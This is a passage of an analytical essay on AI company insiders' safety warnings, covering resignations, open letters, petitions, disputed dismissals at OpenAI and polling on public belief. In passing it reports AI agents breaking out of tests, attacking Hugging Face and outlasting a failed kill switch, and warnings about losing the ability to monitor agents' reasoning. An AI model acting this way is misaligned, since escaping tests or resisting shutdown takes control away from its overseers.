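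Anthropic did not officially reply at first, but within days Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Unlike Philip Morris, which had denied suppressing DeNoble's research, Amodei accepted most of the criticism. But paddo objects that he did so while publishing a plan to keep building. If a chief executive agrees that the danger is real and continues anyway, the remaining dispute is about what the company should do.

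### David Robinson's case against trial and error

In early October 2026, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI, calling the company's culture broken. In about three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

Robinson mainly objected to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he argued that this method makes occasional failures inevitable, and that the failures could become more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake does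 not lead to disaster.

He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to a later incident in which an emergency "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. These examples support his claim that failures occur, but they cannot show that a slower company would have avoided them. Aviation is also a weaker model for safety than it sounds, because Boeing worked under rules meant to provide layers of protection and still equipped the 737 MAX with a version of MCAS that relied on a single sensor.

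OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had taken steps to pause training after the summer's incidents, though Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pausing after an accident does not answer Robinson's objection, because he wanted the company to prevent the accident.

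Altman has long offered a better defence of trial and error, arguing that public access to AI reveals flaws early, when people can still correct them. This works if early failures are small and people notice them, but it would not work for an irreversible failure, the kind Robinson feared.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to accept four principles:

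1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
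4. It will not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks with the public after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle would have given employees the most protection. Suppose a tester had an unpublished result showing that a safeguard did not work. Under the third principle, the tester could tell the public about the concern but would have to protect trade secrets. Under the fourth, the tester could publish the result if the company had no proper anonymous channel, or if the tester had used the channel and it had failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, but a company could still reasonably worry about an employee deciding alone that other channels had failed.

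Thirteen people signed the letter, seven by name and six anonymously. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees were anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. This pattern fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation. But anonymity meant that readers could not question the signatories with the most recent knowledge of OpenAI.

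The letter's central factual claims were that companies hold important information about risks and do not have to share it, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from revealing it. The signatories described none of this information, as expected of people bound by such agreements. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Neither was the independent channel requested in the letter's second principle.

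### The petition to pace AI development

In "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026, AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. A company that tried might fall behind, and rivals would find it hard to trust an agreement without a way to check that everyone was keeping to it.

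akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. Nanda signed again, and so did Daniel Ziegler, who had put his name to the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee and now worked at Anthropic. By the time the count had reached nearly 1,400, Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that it amounted to 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading companies.

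| | Right to Warn (June 2024) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The US government |
| Request | Freedom to criticise and report risks | Tools for slowing AI development later |
| Reply | OpenAI defended its record and existing channels | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

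The 2026 petition attracted far more support than the 2024 letter, partly because it was safer to sign. The letter's signatories asked their employers to give up powers over staff, while the petition did not accuse any company or require one to change what it was doing. Even so, almost a quarter of the petition's signatories withheld their names, although their bosses had endorsed it. Some may still have feared the consequences, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

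Critics often suspect that people who sign such petitions want to advertise their products or obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He could vouch only for people he knew. Still, promoting a product is not a very plausible motive for hundreds of junior staff who asked to remain anonymous, though it is harder to rule out for executives.

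### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, in April 2024. Transformer cites a report that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

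He had also sent OpenAI's board a memo saying that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Neither side disputes that he raised security concerns before OpenAI dismissed him. They disagree over how much the memo mattered, and whether the document he shared was confidential depends on text the public has not seen. The memo and the sharing of the document could both have contributed to his dismissal. A company might dismiss an employee it found troublesome for a minor breach that it would overlook in someone it wanted to keep.

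### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the idea behind the July petition, according to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's leadership and published on 8 October.

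Each of the three gave a slightly different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed that the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
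- Wang wrote that the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for work and had not managed to get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, she clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It added that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that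 each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. METR declined to comment.

Wang acknowledges in her letter that she opened the email, and OpenAI's first statement objected to how staff had accessed information. The dispute is whether she opened it innocently. Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni had contact with outside evaluators, but they disagree over whether this broke the rules. The letter says the researchers followed the working norms of the time and kept board members and senior executives informed. If so, there should be messages that support this, but neither side has published any. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

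All three researchers had expressed alarm in public while they worked at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak as saying he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism, which helps its case. But it could honestly say that it had never dismissed anyone for their opinions and still have punished people for giving information too freely to its outside evaluators.

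The motive for the dismissals may never become clear, but whatever it was, colleagues are left to guess how they may work with outside evaluators. Altman had promised these evaluators more access to OpenAI before the dismissals, and their work depends on employees who are willing to answer questions. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but clear written rules would be better evidence of that agreement.

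OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute in February. According to KFGO, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Here too, the public has only two conflicting explanations, whereas Philip Morris's lawyers put their threat to DeNoble in writing, and it later became evidence.

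### Whether to leave or stay

On the day the three researchers published their letter, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, advising others to go. Some had already left. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists four people who left after Coxon: O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, and Benton, who had vouched for Coxon's account while still at Anthropic. Coxon, O'Callahan, Chughtai and Engels had signed the July petition.

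People who leave can criticise a company without risking their jobs, and they stop contributing to work they consider reckless. Their presence may also have reassured the public, since a company can point to its safety team whether or not managers follow the team's advice. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish about risk. If he is right, researchers who stay may produce work that nobody outside the company is allowed to read.

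The argument for staying is that someone has to do the safety work, and a company might replace a worried researcher with a less worried one. METR and Redwood also needed someone like Korbak to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff can also warn the public without resigning. The day before Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

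But companies justify the race with the same argument employees give for staying, that whoever took their place might care less. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a different culture, but that events inside OpenAI moved so fast that this was next to impossible.

The choice also depends on the job. Coxon had made Anthropic's models more powerful before leaving, while Robinson, who left OpenAI, had written about the dangers of its models. Bengio's advice is therefore riskier for safety researchers, unless their company was ignoring them anyway, than for people like Coxon. Coxon urged researchers to use their position while they had it to "call for different conditions", possibly including agreements between companies to slow down or a temporary ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

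A third option is to move to a more careful company, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, and their company soon competed with it. In 2026, Coxon made the same move as Leike because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but decided that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

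### Which claims have held up

The claims fall into forecasts, reports of company conduct and reports of incidents, though several people made more than one kind.

| Person | Claim | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | General AI may arrive much sooner than he had thought | Forecast | Progress since 2023 supports it |
| Hinton, Coxon | AI could cause a catastrophe or kill everyone | Forecast | Untested |
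| Leike | OpenAI left his team short of computing power | Conduct | Later reporting supports it |
| Sharma | People at Anthropic face pressure to set aside their values | Conduct | Too vague to test |
| Hitzig | OpenAI's promises about advertising will not last | Forecast about conduct | Untested |
| Coxon | AI staff privately fear that AI could kill everyone | Conduct (what staff say) | Named colleagues confirmed their own fears |
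| Coxon | Racing will make companies cut corners | Forecast about conduct | Disputed |
| Coxon, Robinson | AI agents have broken out of tests | Incident | OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed it |
| Robinson | OpenAI relies too much on trial and error | Conduct | OpenAI disputes it |
| Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni | OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns | Conduct | OpenAI denies it |

The reports of incidents have held up best, but they gave the public little new information. The companies had already announced the break-ins when Coxon and Robinson cited them. Hinton's forecast about timing has also held up well. In early September 2026, a little over three years after he spoke, OpenAI said that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, a term that people define in different ways.

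The evidence does not clearly contradict any of the claims in the table, but this is weak support for them, because several are too vague to refute or concern events that have not had time to happen. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his charge that neither company is acting responsibly makes sense only if joining the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant. His worry about what competition does to a company has some support. In February 2026, before he arrived, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, according to The Next Web.

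The forecasts of extinction also do not seem to depend on anything that only insiders know. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade, so it is more pessimistic than a direct comparison with these figures suggests. But The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. Exxon's scientists also forecast roughly what scientists elsewhere did, but those climate forecasts agreed with one another much more closely than the AI forecasts do.

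None of the six people who resigned is known to have released internal company documents with their warning. The main exception among the AI disclosures is the set of OpenAI exit papers that Kelsey Piper published in 2024, which concerned contracts, not the safety of a model. Confidentiality agreements and the risk of helping someone misuse the technology partly explain the lack of documents. No document could prove a forecast of extinction, but records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power would have settled Leike's complaint. Robinson's could be tested against drafts of the 12 safety reports and the emails in which managers set the launch dates.

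## Why people believe or dismiss AI insiders

AI employees have released few documents with their warnings, so people have had to judge the warnings largely by who gave them and why. Critics have offered several reasons to discount what these insiders say. Some are good reasons to doubt a particular forecast, but none justifies ignoring everything the insiders have reported.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

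Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies that have raised so much capital need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a product, and complains that journalists repeat insiders' percentages without asking for evidence.

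The best reply to people who dismiss the insiders' warnings is that the warnings are bad for business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded to Anthropic's researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed to grow fast to justify their valuations.

Neither side has measured the effect on sales, but Serazio's own research makes the advertising theory less convincing. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The companies' paid advertisements show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Serazio also says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. If so, a true and honest warning would help too, and its advertising value is not evidence of whether it is right. It is more reasonable to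 suspect a commercial motive in executives, who profit from a high valuation, than in a researcher who has resigned and suggests a temporary ban on improving models.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story the AI industry has imposed. But Nate Soares, who works at a nonprofit, had been warning of extinction for years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Soares told reporters that the message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*.

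### Distraction and favourable rules

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. In Kayser-Bril's account, cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about future harms to draw attention away from present ones.

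Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on more powerful models, which Kayser-Bril says none of the executives observed. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, according to Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026).

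Researchers at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Readers of the catastrophic headlines became more afraid of catastrophe but still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

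The public can evidently worry about both. The experiments do not show whether legislators can, since a parliament has limited time and may drop one subject to take up another. But the order of events in Europe does not show that talk of extinction weakened the AI Act, because companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to oppose strict rules.

Some people also suspect that companies want regulation that will hurt their competitors. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and hoped to frighten the government into eliminating its rivals. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Reuters as reporting that the biggest AI companies want less regulation, or to shape the rules as governments write them. The wish to shape the rules partly supports the suspicion and is a good reason to read a company's proposals closely. But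 it does not explain why Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI.

### Whether Coxon was too junior

The Daily Wire also objected that Coxon was an entry-level employee who had spent at most five months at Anthropic and had no highly specialised knowledge. It complained, fairly, that the *Wall Street Journal* did not mention how new he was until the tenth paragraph. But Coxon had been doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years.

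More senior people were also alarmed. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, posted that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). That week OpenAI appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board. Ghaffary quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

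Seniority matters when a claim depends on access. A new employee, for example, could not easily know what the board had discussed. But Coxon's main inside claim was that his colleagues were privately afraid, and more senior colleagues confirmed it, so his own rank hardly matters.

### Why they keep building it

Zeteo, a left-leaning news site, listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had voiced alarm within 72 hours. It asked what had taken them so long and mocked those still at AI companies. Drake Thomas of Anthropic had apparently said he would burn his equity if it improved humanity's chances. Zeteo doubted he and his colleagues would do so once the company's share sale brought in billions.

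Insiders who warn about AI but keep building it usually say that less responsible competitors would build it anyway. An engineer who accepts this can believe both that the danger is large and that resigning would barely reduce it.

People often fail to act on what they believe, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to their beliefs. In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults by Yahoo News and YouGov, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Using a chatbot, however, contributes much less to the danger than building one.

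Insiders who stay in their jobs still deserve some suspicion, because the argument about competitors is very convenient for someone with a high salary and unvested shares. This financial interest is a reason to doubt their judgement about whether to stay, but a weaker reason to doubt that they think the technology is dangerous. It does not apply to Coxon, who left.

### Vague and undocumented warnings

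When the "right to warn" letter came out in June 2024, the technology newsletter Platformer found its charges lacking in substance. According to its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

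Jones similarly objected that Coxon had given no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone. The Daily Wire added that the systems running nuclear power plants and most other critical infrastructure are physically separate from the internet, so breaking into a website is far from causing mass death. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do.

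These complaints are partly unfair. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may have kept the 2024 signatories from saying more. Coxon did propose international cooperation and possibly the temporary ban. Hubinger described a route to disaster in which AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Jones says there is no evidence of such self-improvement, but Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had found it happening faster than expected.

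But several steps separate self-improving AI from human extinction, and each needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone. Multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can mislead, because the steps may depend on one another. A credible forecast would include its assumptions and the evidence that would change it.

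Insiders may also know little about the dangers they warn of. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays Marcus's point that most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. Someone who trains models can judge how fast they are improving, but may be no better than a layperson at judging whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerated how soon the danger would arrive, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

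Vagueness is the best reason to discount an insider's date or percentage. It is a weak objection to the accounts of break-ins by AI agents, because the companies and at least one victim have described them in detail.

### Members of a movement

Some critics say the people giving the warnings had made up their minds beforehand. The Daily Wire relied on Parker Thayer, who reported that officers of three groups campaigning on AI had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Two of the groups, and an affiliate of the third, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Asked by a Fox News interviewer, Coxon said he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone. People who campaign on AI for a living would probably have shared such a post quickly without prompting, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination.

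A better version of the objection to insiders' warnings is that many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, and then work among others who feel the same. Ten colleagues may agree because they learned the same arguments from the same few books, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than if each had reached the view independently.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety ideas were also the least concerned. This could be because knowledge causes worry or because worried people seek out knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an evening event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded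 AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

The arguments can therefore persuade newcomers, at least those interested enough to attend, but they may still be wrong. The worry also extends beyond a small movement. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, although the Hindustan Times article calls the view that AI *will* cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. A listener can reasonably give less weight to the number of safety researchers who agree and still consider their reasons.

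### What a personal sacrifice proves

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Accepting such a cost is evidence of sincerity if someone who did not believe the warning would have refused to.

An insider's losses from speaking out have to be weighed against any gains. Big Technology notes that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. The Daily Wire points out that outsiders don't know how much Coxon's OpenAI equity is worth. He might profit if his warning made OpenAI look more powerful, though a ban on improving its models would presumably reduce the value of his shares.

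Even a great personal sacrifice doesn't show that a forecast is right, because people also give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. What Jeffrey Wigand went through made him more believable, but Brown & Williamson's own documents were much stronger evidence that he was right. Keeping a job doesn't prove that an insider is insincere either, since Hubinger spoke just as bluntly while still at Anthropic.

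### How far a warning should change someone's mind

A warning is good evidence if insiders would be much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any warning. Insiders warn about 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. How much a warning changes that 10% chance depends on how many of the 900 harmless technologies they also warn about.

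| Share of harmless technologies that insiders warn about | False warnings | True warnings | Chance that a given warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| 30% | 270 | 60 | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 60 | 25% |
| 6% | 54 | 60 | 53% |

In the first row, insiders are as likely to warn about a harmless technology as a dangerous one, so a warning doesn't change the probability that the technology is dangerous. In the last row, they rarely raise a false alarm, and a single warning raises that probability to slightly above 50%.

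The example also shows that a sacrifice can be weak evidence that a warning is true. Some of the 270 false warnings in the second row could come from people who do not believe what they are saying. If these made up a third, and warning required a sacrifice that only sincere people would make, the other 180 false warnings, all honest mistakes, would remain. The chance that a given warning was true would rise only from 18% to 25%.

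A second insider's warning would raise the chance in the second row from 18% to about 31% if that person had reached the same conclusion independently, but would leave it at 18% if they were only repeating the first insider.

General statements that AI could be catastrophic probably belong in the upper rows, because many people in the industry would make them whether or not the danger was real. A specific claim that others can check, such as the Boeing engineers' point about the single sensor, belongs nearer the bottom, because few people would make one up or get it wrong. But people do not need to think a catastrophe more likely than not before they act, just as they would refuse to board an aircraft with an 18% chance of crashing.

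### How often past alarms were false

Nobody has measured how often insiders warn about harmless technologies, and the nearest evidence concerns regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had overreacted to a supposed danger to health or the environment. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four cases met this test.

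| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu programme |

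The false alarm most like an AI forecast is the swine flu scare of 1976. That January, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus that had killed tens of millions of people, and the outbreak fitted three popular theories about when epidemics return. Experts at a meeting with President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

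Those experts were wrong even though they were sincere and well qualified, so there is no need to explain their error by marketing or ambition. Even so, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly a mistake, given what people knew and how many might have died. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The AI employees' July 2026 petition made a similar proposal when it asked for the means to slow development later.

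Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not show how often warnings turn out to be false. They took their cases largely from lists compiled by critics of regulation, which leave out many true and false warnings that did not interest those critics. Their strict definition of a false alarm also excludes alarms on which no government acted, including the false one about the MMR vaccine. Counting all 11 of those unregulated alarms as false, which is probably too harsh, would bring the total to 15 of the 43 cases in which the risk was either real or false, or about 35%. Their sample cannot support their general conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

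The study is even weaker evidence about AI. The researchers did not select cases in which an insider had given the warning, and scientists could test most of the dangers on animals or measure them in people. A forecast that AI might kill everyone could remain classified as "uncertain or disputed" for decades.

### When the company agrees with the warning

AI companies have not treated people who give general warnings the way Brown & Williamson treated Wigand. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic told Ghaffary that it had "always been transparent" about AI's "unprecedented risks", and OpenAI pointed to an essay on the subject by its chief scientist. Commentators made most of the attacks on Coxon's motives and background.

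Insiders at Anthropic don't have to leak a memo to prove that the company's leaders think AI could be catastrophic, because the leaders say so publicly. By contrast, it took decades and millions of pages of documents to establish what tobacco executives believed.

It also makes the warning less newsworthy. If a tobacco executive had told Congress in 1994 that nicotine was addictive, everyone would have understood that the admission was against the company's interest. By 2023, heads of AI companies had already signed a public statement about extinction risk, so another such remark from one of them reveals little. In 2024 Platformer, which was broadly sympathetic to people who give early warnings, wrote that the safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious". But the reaction to Coxon two years later was still huge, so familiarity cannot have made the public stop listening altogether.

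Companies also tend to agree only with the general claim that AI is dangerous. OpenAI accepts that claim but disputes David Robinson's account of its safety culture and the three dismissed researchers' account of why they lost their jobs. People who hear the company endorse a general warning may wrongly assume that it has also accepted the criticism of its own conduct.

### Views, beliefs and behaviour

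Jan Leike's resignation post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma's, in February 2026, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and The Daily Wire later put the figure above 150 million.

Coxon's message reached an audience a hundred times the size of Sharma's, though it was not obviously stronger. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon spoke at a better moment, because Americans had turned against the building of data centres earlier in 2026 and were already annoyed with the industry. In one survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a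 false one, so Coxon's larger audience is not evidence that he was more likely to be right.

The number of views Coxon's posts received does not show how many people believed them. Soon after the posts, two polls asked Americans about AI and human survival. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September and found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that supporters of the two parties gave similar answers. In the later poll, by Quinnipiac, almost three in four said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

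These results cannot show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind. The Yahoo poll had found widespread fear almost a year earlier, but it offered different answers, so its 53% cannot be meaningfully compared with a later figure. Pew Research Center has asked the same question every year since 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned. That series shows no visible change after Leike's and Sharma's warnings. Before Coxon spoke, another repeated poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

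People can also believe in a danger without giving it much thought. In late 2025 YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic about their fears. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 64% chose job losses, while 27% chose a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the least common answer. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, so a chief executive's agreement with a warning may not convince many people that it is sincere.

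No published experiment seems to have varied who delivers an AI extinction warning, so it is unclear whether people believe a departing researcher more than a chief executive or a professor. The Zurich researchers varied the message rather than the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is also about how to frame AI risks, and cites psychological research suggesting that people avoid or reject messages that remind them of death. A researcher could test the speaker's effect by showing everyone the same warning attributed to different people, with and without a mention of the money the speaker gave up. The study should ask separately whether participants think the speaker is sincere, whether they think the forecast is right and what they are willing to do about it, because the answers may well differ.

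In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, but fewer (48%) wanted to pause AI development. Another 31% wanted it to continue.

Some people changed their behaviour that September, usually in small ways. Parents at a school hockey game in New Jersey questioned their congressman about AI. A counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her friends, and a few agreed with her that everyone should use AI less. At Ketryx, which makes compliance software for medical-device manufacturers, about half the customers raised worries about AI in calls that week, and the staff decided to review all their risk-management systems.

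## How long each warning took to be heard and acted on

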